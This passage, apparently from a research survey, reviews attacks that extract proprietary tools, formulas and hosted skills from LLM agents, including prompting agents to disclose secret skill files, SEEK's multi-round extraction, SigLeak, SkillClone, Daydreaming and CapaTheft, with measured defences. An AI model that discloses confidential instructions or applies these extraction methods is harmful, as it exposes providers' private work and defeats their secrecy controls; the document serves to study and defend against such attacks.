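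The researchers also built private agents on three commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPTs, Coze and Dify. Each agent had the test tools and an instruction not to disclose its sources. ToolSiphon still worked on all three with 200 questions, though it recovered less from GPTs on some datasets. The results show that these platforms don't prevent extraction by default. The researchers attacked only agents they had made, so they didn't test how much an attacker could get from a business that watches its customers' accounts for unusual activity.

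### Recovering a private formula

Some tools use a secret formula to calculate something, such as a credit score or an insurance price. ToolSiphon's tests cover only tools that return stored records, but methods for recovering such formulas predate LLM agents. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed how customers of prediction services could work out the models behind them.

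The simplest case is a linear score, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds a constant. With n inputs there are n weights and one constant, and each exact answer gives one equation, so n + 1 independent answers determine the formula. Take an invented credit score with two inputs, income in thousands of dollars (x₁) and number of missed payments (x₂):

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

A customer asks for three scores.

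| Income, x₁ | Missed payments, x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 400 |
| 60 | 0 | 420 |
| 50 | 1 | 360 |

The first two applicants differ by 10 in income and 20 in score, so w₁ = 2. The first and third differ by one missed payment, so w₂ = −40. Putting these weights into the first row gives 400 = 2 × 50 + b, so b = 300. The customer can now calculate every other score without the tool.

The answers have to be independent. For example, answers for three applicants with no missed payments would reveal nothing about w₂, however much the applicants' incomes differed. Randomly chosen inputs almost always work, as *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) notes.

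Tramèr and colleagues applied this to logistic regression, a common model that turns such a score, s, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and therefore s = ln(p / (1 − p))

A logistic regression model's exact probability gives its exact score, which is a weighted sum of the n inputs plus a constant, so n + 1 linearly independent queries are enough to solve for the weights and the constant. "Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" reports that the attack needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, in tests on one group of models. The paper also notes that Google and BigML let model owners charge for each prediction, so a customer who needed more than n + 1 predictions could save money by extracting the model first.

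Rounding turns each equation into a range. Suppose the credit tool rounds to the nearest 10. Each score may then be off by up to 5, and the difference between two scores by up to 10. With incomes 10 apart, the customer learns only that w₁ lies between 1 and 3. With incomes 100 apart, the range shrinks to between 1.9 and 2.1. Rounding protects a formula best when inputs can vary only a little or when each query is expensive. A copier who needs only roughly correct scores may not need the exact weights.

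If the tool returns rounded probabilities, the uncertainty in s depends on the answer. A probability that rounds to 50% leaves a range of possible values about 0.04 wide, while one that rounds to 99% leaves a range about 1.1 wide. If the tool gives only a yes or no, the customer can still look for the boundary between the two. These answers don't reveal the absolute size of the weights, the constant and the pass mark, because doubling all of them would leave every decision unchanged. A copy can therefore make the same decisions without it.

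The customer reaches the formula through the model, which may leave out an input, misread it, estimate the score without calling the tool, or describe the result only as "fair". If the model drops the missed payment from the third applicant's details, the tool returns 400 and the customer wrongly concludes that missed payments don't matter. Unlike rounding errors, which are small and have a known limit, these mistakes can be any size.

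Extra queries can expose errors. In the example, an applicant with an income of 60 and one missed payment should score 380. Any other result means one of the four answers is wrong or the formula isn't linear. A customer who can see the tool calls and their results avoids most of this trouble, because the trace contains the exact inputs and output.

Real formulas may also be more complicated. If a formula with 20 inputs can include the square of each input and the product of every pair, it has 231 unknown numbers instead of 21. Finding them still takes a modest number of queries, but the customer has to know or guess the formula's form.

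### Live data, payments and customers' accounts

A rebuilt document store starts going out of date as soon as the copier finishes it. If 5% of the original records change each month at random, 54% of a perfect copy is still current after a year. A copy that began with 74.3% of the records would then have current versions of about 40% of the originals. Share prices or hotel vacancies may be out of date within an hour. The copier has to buy a live feed, keep querying the victim, or leave the function out.

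Permissions are different because the answers contain nothing to rebuild them from. Zang and colleagues tested this by dividing their records among three membership levels. The backend checked the user's account and removed any records above its level before the agent saw them. ToolSiphon recovered no forbidden records in any of the nine combinations of dataset and level, though it still recovered an average of 68.6% of the records each account was allowed to see.

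Such controls may be uncommon. Zang and colleagues examined the documentation of 4,626 tools that return information and found no mention of restrictions on particular records or users for 56.2% of them. Of 735 official Dify plugins, 76.2% had no such restrictions in their code. Some of these tools may have controls elsewhere, and many probably serve data that every user is meant to see.

The same reasoning applies to tools that take actions. A student model can learn from traces to write a refund request with the right order number and amount, but the payment company will reject it unless the copier has an authorised account.

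The provider often doesn't own that authority either. An agent can manage a customer's email because the customer gave it access to the mailbox, and the customer can give a rival the same access. Such rights protect a provider only if they are hard for competitors to get, as with a banking licence or an exclusive data contract.

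## Copying hidden instructions and skills

Some of what a company knows about a job is in written procedures rather than in its model or databases. For example, a security company may have spent years working out which network alerts an analyst should look at, and it can give an agent the result as a skill. A copier who obtains or rebuilds that skill can install it on another agent.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

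Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder whose only required file is `SKILL.md`, which holds the skill's name, description and instructions. Scripts and reference files are optional.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains how Claude loads a skill in stages, using a PDF skill as its example. The system prompt contains only the name and description of each installed skill. When a user asks Claude to fill in a form, Claude reads the full `SKILL.md` and then a second file about forms that `SKILL.md` points to. It can also run the skill's Python script to list the form's fields without reading the script. A single task may therefore use only a small part of a large skill, and a customer sees only the effects of that part.

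A system prompt differs from a skill because the model reads the whole prompt on every request. A tool schema describes how to call a tool but not how to do a job with it. In the security-alert example, a schema might specify that `port_entropy` takes a list of traffic flows, while the skill would give the entropy level that justifies waking an analyst. Anthropic draws a similar line between skills, which supply procedures, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services and data.

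Skills are much easier to transfer than model weights. The seven that Tsai and colleagues tried to steal total about 80 kilobytes, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* says that people can store skills in Google Drive and share them like other files. Skills also work in many agents. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. Willison (2025) reported that the standard's homepage listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among its adopters, and that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex.

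A copied skill needs no training, only an agent that can follow it, though a weaker agent may follow it badly.

Anyone who buys a skill as a download already has the files. A hosted skill is harder to copy because it stays on the provider's servers and customers pay only for the work it does. Researchers have tried three ways to copy hosted skills.

| Route | What the attacker has to see | What the attacker gets |
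|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An answer that repeats the instructions | The text, often word for word |
| Inference from traces | Tool calls and their results | New instructions that lead to similar steps |
| Inference from finished work | Final answers and returned files | New instructions or code that give similar results |

### Getting the agent to repeat its instructions

An agent has to read a skill's instructions to follow them, and a model can usually repeat what is in its context. The provider can tell the agent to keep the skill secret, but that is just another instruction, which a user's request may contradict.

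*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested how easily agents disclose a skill. The researchers installed ten popular public skills on the coding agent OpenCode and tried to extract one of them, `find-skills`, which helps users find other skills. They ran OpenCode on five models in turn: GPT-5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They generated 120 requests, ten in each of twelve styles, and sent each request up to three times.

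The researchers measured leakage in four ways. An answer counted as an exact match only if it contained the whole skill, apart from differences such as spacing and capital letters. ROUGE-L measured how many words the answer and the skill shared in the same order, and cosine similarity compared numerical representations of their meaning. A language model also estimated how much of the skill had leaked, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers scored only the best of the answers to each request, so the results apply to an attacker who keeps trying.

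Requests with no special framing produced an exact match 48% of the time, with an average leakage estimate of 0.91. Their exact-match rate ranged from 90% with GPT-5 to zero with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's answers still had a leakage estimate of 0.69, so the exact-match rate understates how much it leaked. The most successful style of request produced exact matches 72% of the time. Codex and Claude Code also leaked most of the skill, and the team reports successful extractions on the ChatGPT and Claude websites.

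Wang and colleagues then tried defences at three points. A language model that screened requests caught all 120 attacks and let through all 120 harmless requests, though the attacks were not designed to get past it. A detailed secrecy instruction called SkillGuard-5 eliminated exact matches, but some content still leaked in reworded form. A filter that checked answers for shared words and meaning also eliminated exact matches and raised no false alarms.

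The paper's figures for translated and reworded skills are harder to interpret. They show that the combined filter let almost all of this text through, while an exact-copy filter blocked nearly all of it. One would expect the opposite, since a translation contains no exact copy. The paper may have swapped the two sets of figures, so its conclusion that the combined filter was too permissive is uncertain.

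Those experiments mostly used public skills that the researchers had installed themselves. *SEEK* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 skills that came with eight agent platforms for scientists. All eight platforms leaked at least one skill, and four leaked every tested skill after a single direct request. Biomni leaked nothing to single requests but disclosed all six of its tested skills within 20 rounds of questions. A leak counted as successful if it scored at least 0.7 out of 1, so some successful leaks were incomplete copies. The scores for the three closed platforms are less certain because they relied on the consistency of the agent's answers and its stated confidence.

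The SEEK attack keeps notes across conversations and uses partial answers to choose its next question. When the researchers added a secrecy instruction to the OpenScience platform, the simpler attacks failed on all six skills, but SEEK still extracted one in the eleventh round. The interfaces of two other platforms, Biomni and SciencePal, display the complete skill files that the agent reads while it works, so a customer may not need an attack to get them.

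### Inferring a skill from traces

An attacker who can see the agent's steps doesn't need to ask for its instructions. *Agent Skills Matter* (Geng, He and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SigLeak, a method that gives the agent ordinary tasks and looks for habits that come from the skill. For example, one spreadsheet agent may write formulas, while another calculates the values itself and enters them.

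SigLeak runs each task twice, the second time with an instruction not to use any skills, to separate the skill's effects from the underlying model's usual behavior. Behavior that appears only in the first run probably comes from the skill, provided the agent followed the instruction. This gives the attacker something close to Tsai and colleagues' Differential level without a separate copy of the agent.

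The attack starts with six tasks that involve many decisions, such as which tool to use and how to recover from an error. The attacker's model drafts a skill from the differences between the paired runs, then designs new tasks to fill gaps in the draft. In the main experiments, each attack used up to 12 pairs of runs.

Geng and colleagues tested the copies on five kinds of task, including spreadsheets, web search and mathematics, with six combinations of model and harness. On average, agents succeeded 6.9 percentage points more often with a copied skill than with none. The original skills raised success by about 9.0 points, so the copies provided roughly three quarters of the benefit.

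Much of this gain did not depend on the hidden skill. A skill that a model wrote from the public task description alone added 3.3 points, so the traces account for only about 3.6 of SigLeak's 6.9. A simpler method that summarised six normal runs, without paired comparisons, added 3.7 points. SigLeak did better, but it also had more runs to learn from.

The copies reproduced only about a fifth of the original skills' specific rules, but they were not generic. In a separate test with three skills for working with research papers, every copy was most similar to its own original. One copy scored 19.6% for similarity to its original and at most 4.2% for either of the other two originals.

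### Inferring a skill from finished work

Withholding the trace stops SigLeak, but customers still need to see the final answers. *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction* (Hua, Xu and Li, 2026) describes SkillClone, an attack that uses only those answers.

In the paper's invented example, a skill sorts documents into "urgent", "review" and "normal". The attacker suspects that length matters and submits two budget reviews. The service labels the 500-word one "normal" and the 501-word one "review", so the cutoff is above 500 words. It labels a 600-word report on a neutral subject "normal", so length alone is not enough for a "review" label. The attacker's model writes a program containing these rules, compares the program's answers with the service's on new documents, and corrects the program where the two disagree.

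The researchers tested SkillClone on 30 skills whose correct answers a program could calculate, including 21 from public collections. On the models that followed the skills most reliably, the copies of 19 of the 21 public skills beat a trivial strategy, such as always giving the most common answer. The next table gives the copies' average accuracy on new inputs in a simpler set-up, where the researchers put each of the 21 skills directly into the context of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

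| What the skill hides | Skills | Copy written from the public description alone | Copy after 162 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of rules | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Numeric formulas | 4 | 2% | 94% |
| Procedures | 3 | 68% | 77% |
| Lookup tables | 8 | 19% | 68% |
| Threshold rules | 4 | 43% | 59% |

Formulas are easy to copy for the same reason as the credit score in the previous section. For example, SkillClone recovered the factor of 1.30 that one skill applied to salaries to cover benefits and taxes. Threshold rules were much harder to copy. The trivial strategy scored 48% on them, and with 162 queries the attacker scored only 11 points higher.

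All the skills were public, so the attacker's model could have seen some of them in training. To check this, Hua and colleagues changed the hidden constants and rules in 11 skills. SkillClone still beat a copy written from the description on 10 of them.

Defences against disclosure did little to stop this attack. In one test, a detector for suspicious requests blocked only 4 of 5,508 queries, because the rest looked like ordinary work.

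### How Daydreaming chooses its tasks

SkillClone turns a skill into a single program, while Daydreaming tries to rebuild the skill's whole folder. Daydreaming uses a query only when two plausible versions of the skill would give visibly different results.

In the security-alert example, the attack has three stages:

1. **Behaviour.** The attacker's model proposes that reports list findings either by severity or by time. It writes a task with a minor event early and a serious one later. If the serious event comes first in the report, the agent sorts by severity. Other tasks look for the cutoff at which the agent escalates an alert.
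2. **Overall plan.** The model drafts several plans for the complete skill and compares them in pairs. One plan merges repeated sightings of the same suspicious address, while another lists each sighting. The attacker creates an alert with the address in it twice, runs it on a local agent under each plan, and keeps the plan whose result is closer to the victim's.
3. **Files.** The model writes the files in full. Two versions of a script may differ only in whether they escalate an alert exactly at the cutoff, so the attacker submits an alert with that value.

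The attacker then revises the surviving version and looks for the next difference to test. If two plans differ only in whether a rule is in the instructions or in a script, no task can distinguish them, so Daydreaming chooses one by a fixed rule without sending a query.

Tsai and colleagues show mathematically why it helps an attacker to choose each task after seeing the previous result. Suppose a cutoff lies between 0 and 1, and each task reveals whether one chosen value is above or below it. Testing the middle of the remaining range halves it. After B tasks the range is 1/2ᴮ wide, so its midpoint is wrong by at most 1/2ᴮ⁺¹. An attacker who chooses all B values in advance divides the range into at most B + 1 pieces. At least one piece must be at least 1/(B + 1) wide, so the largest possible error is at least 1/(2(B + 1)). With ten tasks, the largest possible error is about 0.0005 for the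 attacker who uses earlier results and at least 0.045 for the one who chooses in advance.

### How much Daydreaming recovered

Tsai and colleagues report in their abstract that Daydreaming recovered 86.8% of the original skills' capability across seven skills and four victim models. But the main results cover only three victim models, and 86.8% is the highest recovery among them. In the table, recovery is the copy's improvement over having no skill, as a share of the original skills' improvement.

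| Model behind the hosted service | Recovery, individual checks | Recovery, fully solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 86.8% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.8% | 18.2% |

The average recovery on individual checks was 64.7%. Claude Opus 5's copies improved when the attacker could see the traces. The paper's introduction makes the extra access seem to hardly matter because it compares different models: the 86.8% from final outputs is for Kimi K3, while the 87.0% from traces and the 86.0% at the Differential level are for Claude Opus 5.

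Copying each skill took about 32 queries and cost roughly $3 to $15. Defences against disclosure were active throughout, and their detector rejected 251 of 252 attempts to extract the same skills with Wang and colleagues' method.

Agents with Daydreaming's copies also passed more individual checks than those with SigLeak's. In this comparison, agents with SigLeak's copies passed fewer checks than agents with no skill, which conflicts with the gains Geng and colleagues found. The tasks were different, and SigLeak stopped after about seven queries per skill, far fewer than in the original SigLeak experiments.

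The evidence for choosing tasks adaptively is mixed. Tsai and colleagues also tried an attack that wrote 40 tasks in advance. With Claude, its copies fully solved 53.3% of the test tasks, compared with 40.0% for Daydreaming's copies. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 60.0% and 37.1%. Daydreaming did better on individual checks with all three models.

### What the average scores hide

Network intrusion, one of Tsai and colleagues' five test tasks, accounts for about 61% of the original skills' advantage on individual checks. None of the three copies ever fully solved it. The copy from Kimi K3 made up for this by doing better than the original on two other tasks, analysing protein data and auditing software dependencies. Capping those two scores at the original's level lowers the copy's recovery from 86.8% to about 66%.

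The attack's results also vary between runs. When Tsai and colleagues repeated it on Claude Opus 5 as a baseline for testing more defences, the new copies passed 39.5% of the checks, about half as many as the copies in the main experiment and fewer than agents with no skill. The researchers warn against comparing scores from separate reconstructions, but a real attacker would face the same variation and might get a copy that performs worse than using no skill.

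The failure on network intrusion probably comes from missing thresholds. Across the seven skills, the copy from Claude Opus 5 reproduced only one of 31 threshold rules. Hua and colleagues had the same problem with an intrusion-detection skill from the same benchmark. That skill reports a port scan only if traffic reaches more than 100 ports, spreads widely across them, and consists mostly of connection requests. Changing one condition at a time may reveal nothing, because the other two can still fail. SkillClone's copy scored 50%, no better than guessing. Tests the researchers designed by hand around the cutoffs raised this to between 96% and 100%, so someone who already knew where to test could recover the rule from the answers.

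Other copies failed because the attacker never thought of the right rule. When copying a skill that calculated bonuses in the game Civilization VI, SkillClone missed an extra point for districts next to a Government Plaza. Its accuracy stayed near 60% until the researchers told it about the building, then rose to 100%. Large lookup tables are also hard to copy. In a skill with 230 private manufacturing codes, 24 queries revealed only three.

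An exact score can also make a copy look worse than it is. SkillClone scored almost zero on a skill for comparing powerlifters because it used a better-known formula than the original did. The two formulas differ by only about 1% for lifters between 60 and 125 kilograms, so the copy would be good enough for many purposes, but they differ by 5% to 6% at 40 or 200 kilograms.

An attacker can miss a rare rule, and a test of the copy can fail to reveal the gap. If a rule affects one alert in 200, an attacker who submits 32 typical alerts has about a 15% chance of seeing it applied. A copy without the rule would score just half a percentage point lower on a test made of typical alerts, even if the alerts it gets wrong are the most serious ones.

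## Reproducing whole-task performance on a weaker agent

A copier who has obtained a service's skills still needs an agent that can carry them out. Lyu and colleagues gave the same authentic skills to four strong agents and to a cheap, weaker agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. The strong agents solved 76.10% of the tasks on average, and the weaker one solved 30.64%. The researchers' attack, CapaTheft, rewrites the skills in more detail, and with the rewritten skills the weaker agent did about as well as the strong ones.

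### The skill execution gap

C(A, K) is the expected success rate of agent A with skills K over a family of tasks. Let Aᵥ be the strong victim, Aₐ the attacker's weaker agent and Kᵥ the victim's own skills. The skill execution gap is

C(Aᵥ, Kᵥ) − C(Aₐ, Kᵥ)

The strong agents solved 76.10% of the tasks on average, 45.46 percentage points more than the 30.64% the weaker agent solved with the authentic skills. Without any skills, the weaker agent solved 21.13%, so the authentic skills took it only about a sixth of the way to the strong agents' average.

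The gap includes any advantage the strong agent would have had without skills, so measuring how well an agent uses a skill requires comparing its results with and without the skill. Lyu and colleagues don't report that advantage, but they took their tasks from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark that measures it. On that benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 solved 46.8% of 87 tasks without skills and 66.5% with them.

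In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this on tasks that agents rarely solve without the right skills. Those skills raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 18% to 88%, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 2% to 18%. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that skills added 19.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a broader set of 842 tasks. Weaker agents seem to gain less from the same instructions.

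Weaker agents often fail to do what a skill's instructions plainly require. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, read the failed runs of three weak models and found that in 86% of them the model had broken a requirement stated in the skill. In some runs, the model treated a file format as a tool or mistook the skill's examples for the task. In others, it met only some of the requirements or never checked the result. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, found that agents that followed a skill poorly completed less of the task than they did with no skills installed, because they committed to the prescribed tools or format and then didn't finish the procedure.

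An agent can fail a whole task by missing one requirement. In *SkillForgeBench*, skills raised the share of individual requirements met by 5.1 to 7.4 points for every model, but the gains in fully completed tasks differed widely. If a task has ten independent requirements, an agent that improves from 90% to 96% on each one goes from completing 35% of tasks to 66%, while an agent that improves from 70% to 76% goes from 3% to 6%.

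### How CapaTheft rewrites a skill

The attacker extracts the skills from the victim and finds a task that the weaker agent fails even with them. The attacker then submits this task to the victim until the victim solves it, and keeps the trace, which contains tool calls, intermediate files and the results of checks but no hidden reasoning. An auxiliary model, GPT-5.6 Sol in most of the experiments, analyses the runs and writes new instructions for the weaker agent, whose model, harness and tools stay the same throughout.

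One of the paper's tasks is to calculate a correlation between economic series over the business cycle. The original skill has five steps: clean the data, adjust for inflation, take logarithms, separate the long-term trend from the cycle with a standard filter, and calculate the statistics. Its only instruction for cleaning is to "handle missing values and ensure proper time ordering".

The quarterly tables omit repeated year labels. A column might read "2023 I", "II", "III", "IV", "2024 I", "II". The victim carried the year down, so it correctly assigned the first "II" to 2023. The weaker agent assigned figures to the wrong dates before combining them into years, so its correlation would be wrong even if it did everything else correctly.

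CapaTheft begins by turning the victim's run into a general workflow. The auxiliary model groups the tool calls into stages and replaces specific file names and values with references to the task's inputs. For each stage, it also records what should be true at the end and which of the extracted skills applies.

Next, the weaker agent attempts the task five times, and the auxiliary model compares each attempt with the victim's run. It has to ignore harmless differences, such as tool calls made in a different order with the same result, and trace later errors back to the mistake that caused them. A mistake that appears in four of the five attempts gets priority over one that appears once.

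Finally, the auxiliary model edits the parts of the skill related to each mistake. It breaks a broad instruction into smaller ones that specify when to act, what to do, how to check the result and what to do if the check fails. Under the new economics skill, the agent must carry the latest printed year down the column until another year appears, then confirm that every year has each quarter exactly once. The auxiliary model adds similar checks to the inflation adjustment. The weaker agent tries again with the new text, and if a mistake persists, the auxiliary model makes a more detailed edit. The process stops after at most five rounds and needs no further access to the victim.

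Removing any stage sharply lowered the success rate. On five families of tasks, the full method reached 79.07%. Success fell to 55.28% without the comparison of runs, 49.33% without the workflow, and 39.20% when the auxiliary model rewrote the skills freely instead of making targeted edits. Good examples alone helped little. When Trace2Skill, an earlier method that writes skills from successful runs, learned from the victims, the Qwen agent reached between 28.83% and 30.44% across all 20 families, no better than with the original skills.

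### Results across eight pairings

The 20 task families cover six fields and include filling in court forms, finding differences between a PDF and a spreadsheet, and detecting gravitational waves. *SkillsBench* supplies one task for each family. Lyu and colleagues used a language model to create 29 variations of each task, and people checked them, bringing the total to 600 tasks. CapaTheft worked only with the original task in each family. The agents then used the finished skills to attempt each variation three times.

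The researchers paired the four victims with two weaker agents, which ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4-31B in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Using the extracted skills unchanged, the Qwen agent solved 30.64% of the variations and the Gemma agent solved 35.59%.

| Victim | Victim's success | Qwen agent after CapaTheft | Recovery | Gemma agent after CapaTheft | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
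| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.82% | 75.16% | 98.8% | 78.29% | 104.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 80.44% | 72.80% | 87.1% | 70.77% | 85.2% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.51% | 80.16% | 102.9% | 83.72% | 108.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M3 | 69.61% | 71.94% | 104.8% | 73.91% | 107.9% |

The recovery rate is the improvement over the weaker agent with no skills, as a share of the improvement it would need to match the victim. For Claude Code and the Qwen agent, it is

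(75.16 − 21.13) / (75.82 − 21.13) = 54.03 / 54.69 = 98.8%

In five of the eight pairings, the rate exceeds 100%, so the copy solved more tasks than the victim did with the original skills. Lyu and colleagues didn't give the rewritten skills to the victims, which might also have improved with them.

On average, each family took one victim query, an hour of processing and $6.32 of auxiliary-model use. The query count includes only the query that produced the victim's successful run, not those used to extract the skills. The paper also reports an average of 6.34 runs of the weaker agent per family, which is hard to reconcile with its settings. One initial run, five before the first rewrite and five after it would make 11. The real cost may therefore be higher, but even several times $6.32 would be very little for a working copy of a specialised service.

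### How far the results depend on the choice of tasks

Lyu and colleagues included a family only if the victim solved the original task and the weaker agent failed it using the same skills. This is a reasonable way to study whether an attacker can close the gap, but it exaggerates how large the gap usually is. On all 87 tasks in *SkillsBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with skills solved 44.7%, far below its 78.51% on the chosen families, although Lyu and colleagues may have used a newer version of the model. Yang and colleagues also selected tasks on which skills helped strong models much more than weak ones. Across the 607 tasks they started from, skills helped every model slightly, with no clear pattern between strong and weak models.

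The variations stay close to the originals. In the PDF and spreadsheet family, they change an employee's salary, delete some records, reorder the rows or write the numbers in another format. The researchers excluded any variation that needed a new ability, tool, skill or essential stage. The copy therefore had to repeat a known workflow on new data, which takes more than memorising one answer and may be all that a buyer of the service wants.

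The tests may also have been easier for the attacker than copying a real service, because *SkillsBench* comes with automatic checks that showed when the victim had succeeded and when the weaker agent had failed. Someone copying a contract-review service would need another way to find that out. The victims were general agents equipped with the benchmark's public skills, so the experiments don't show how well the attack would work against a company's own specialised product.

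### What the victim's run contributed

A strong auxiliary model wrote the new instructions, so it could have supplied the missing knowledge itself. Lyu and colleagues tested this with Codex as the victim, on five families that GPT-5.6 Sol could not reliably solve without skills.

| Agent | Evidence for the rewrite | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no skills | None | 28.29% |
| Qwen agent, no skills | None | 7.01% |
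| Qwen agent, rewritten skills | Its own failures | 43.28% |
| Qwen agent, rewritten skills | Its own failures and the victim's successful run | 71.27% |

The Qwen agent gained 36 points without the victim's run, more than half of the total improvement, and another 28 points with it. The table has no result for the unmodified skills on these five families, so some of the 36 points may come from the skills that the auxiliary model started with. Even if a provider hid every step of its agent's work, an attacker could still learn from the weaker agent's failures.

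Rewriting a skill can help a weak agent even when there are no runs to learn from. Yang and colleagues gave Kimi K3 the task, the skill, a list of the weak agent's tools and general advice on how weak models fail. Its rewrites raised the scores of three weak models by 5.1 to 14.1 points. When the weak models rewrote the skills themselves under the same conditions, their average score fell slightly.

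CapaTheft also works with auxiliary models other than GPT-5.6 Sol. Success was 70.45% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in that role and 73.52% with Qwen3.8 Max. This makes the attack easier to carry out, but an attacker may not need all of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was one of the four victims, and it solved 78.51% of the tasks with the original skills. An attacker who can use it to rewrite skills could install the extracted skills on it directly and skip the remaining steps. CapaTheft's main benefit would then be that a smaller, cheaper model can perform the tasks afterwards.

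It is also unclear whether the successful run has to come from the victim. GPT-5.6 Sol might have produced one itself with the extracted skills, but the researchers tested it only without them.

### Smaller gains on more varied tasks

*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method for companies that want to use existing skills on cheaper models. Like CapaTheft, the method compares a strong agent's runs with a weak agent's and edits the skill to fix the differences. It learned from up to 20 training tasks per benchmark. The test tasks varied much more than CapaTheft's. SpreadsheetBench contains real requests from online forums, OfficeQA asks for figures from historical US Treasury documents, and DABench asks questions about data files.

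The last column applies CapaTheft's recovery rate to their results.

| Benchmark | Weak model | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill | Strong model, original skill | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 67.5% | 63% |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% | 67.5% | 18% |
| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% | 59.5% | 11% |
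| OfficeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 57.1% | 4% |
| OfficeQA | GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% | 57.1% | 24% |
| DABench | GPT-4.1 mini | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% | 86.0% | 53% |
| DABench | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 100% |
| DABench | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 74.0% | 5% |

The adapted skill beat the original every time, but only one weak model matched the strong one. This is probably because one set of instructions had to serve many different requests, whereas CapaTheft produced separate instructions for each workflow. The models and methods also differ, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. Lan and colleagues conclude that clearer instructions can fix missed steps but do little when the model lacks an ability the step requires. Yang and colleagues give an example from their own rewritten skills, in which a weak model corrected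 a script as instructed but never ran it again.

Adapted skills also help strong agents. On SpreadsheetBench, the skill adapted for GPT-5.4 mini raised GPT-5.4 from 67.5% to 81.3%. The two models were 28.0 points apart with the original skill and 29.8 points apart with the adapted one, so the skill execution gap, as defined at the start of this section, did not narrow. For GPT-4.1 mini, it narrowed from 42.0 points to 28.0. Some of CapaTheft's copies outperformed their victims, but a provider that rewrote its own skills in the same way might move ahead again.

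### Moving the rewritten skills to other agents

Lyu and colleagues tested whether skills written for one weak agent would work on others. They rewrote the skills for five families using the Qwen agent in OpenHands, which reached 79.07%, then installed them unchanged in other agents. Gemma 4-31B in OpenHands solved 72.23% of the tasks. In the Claude Code harness, Qwen solved 84.68% and Gemma 83.33%.

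An attacker could therefore do the work once and share the files, or keep using them after switching to a better model. Scores were higher in Claude Code, but this may be because it is a better harness for these tasks, rather than because the skills work better there. The paper can't rule this out, since it gives no scores for these models in Claude Code with the original skills.

### Four defences

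Lyu and colleagues also repeated the attack against four defences, again on five families and with Codex as the victim.

| Defence | Copy's success | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.07% | 99.0% |
| Secrecy instruction inside the skill (SkillGuard-5) | 74.12% | 90.6% |
| Model that screens requests for extraction attempts | 72.35% | 87.7% |
| Filter that removes skill content from answers | 70.84% | 85.1% |
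| Redacted traces | 68.21% | 80.7% |

The first three defences protect the text of the skills, but they have limited effect because an attacker can start from skills found elsewhere and still watch the victim work. Redacting the traces, which hides intermediate details of that work, was the most effective defence, but it lowered the copy's success by only about 11 points. The attacker still had the finished files and the weaker agent's own failures. The paper reports no repeated reconstructions, so it is unclear whether the smaller differences between defences are real.

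### A narrow service and a general agent

CapaTheft changes only the files that the weaker agent reads. On a task that none of those files covers, the agent has the same ability as before the attack, when it solved 7.01% of the tasks in the five hard families. Fine-tuning on traces instead changes the model's weights and can affect how it handles any task.

A narrow service needs to succeed on one family of tasks, for which someone has already worked out the procedure. A general agent must also handle tasks nobody prepared it for, which means working out a procedure, choosing suitable tools and recovering from problems that no instructions mention. The victims have some of this ability. In the economics task, the victim recognised without being told that a row marked "II" belonged to the year above. CapaTheft's rewritten skill gives the weaker agent that rule for tables of this kind, but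 not the ability to work out other unwritten rules.

A copied skill can be useful beyond a single workflow. Lan and colleagues tested the spreadsheet skill adapted for GPT-4.1 mini on questions about Wikipedia tables, which the method had not used. Accuracy rose from 44.4% with the original skill to 69.2%. For GPT-5.4 mini, it rose only from 75.6% to 77.6%. The agent still had to write its answers into a spreadsheet, so advice about cells and formulas remained useful. Changing the tools themselves would be a harder test. Lv and colleagues did this with fine-tuned models, but CapaTheft's variations kept the tools the same.

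An attacker might try to build a general agent by copying many services. Copying a thousand families at $6.32 each would cost about $6,300 in auxiliary-model use, so money would not be the main obstacle. For each family, the attacker would also need access to a suitable victim, a sample task and a way to check success. The weaker agent would then have to find the right skill among thousands.

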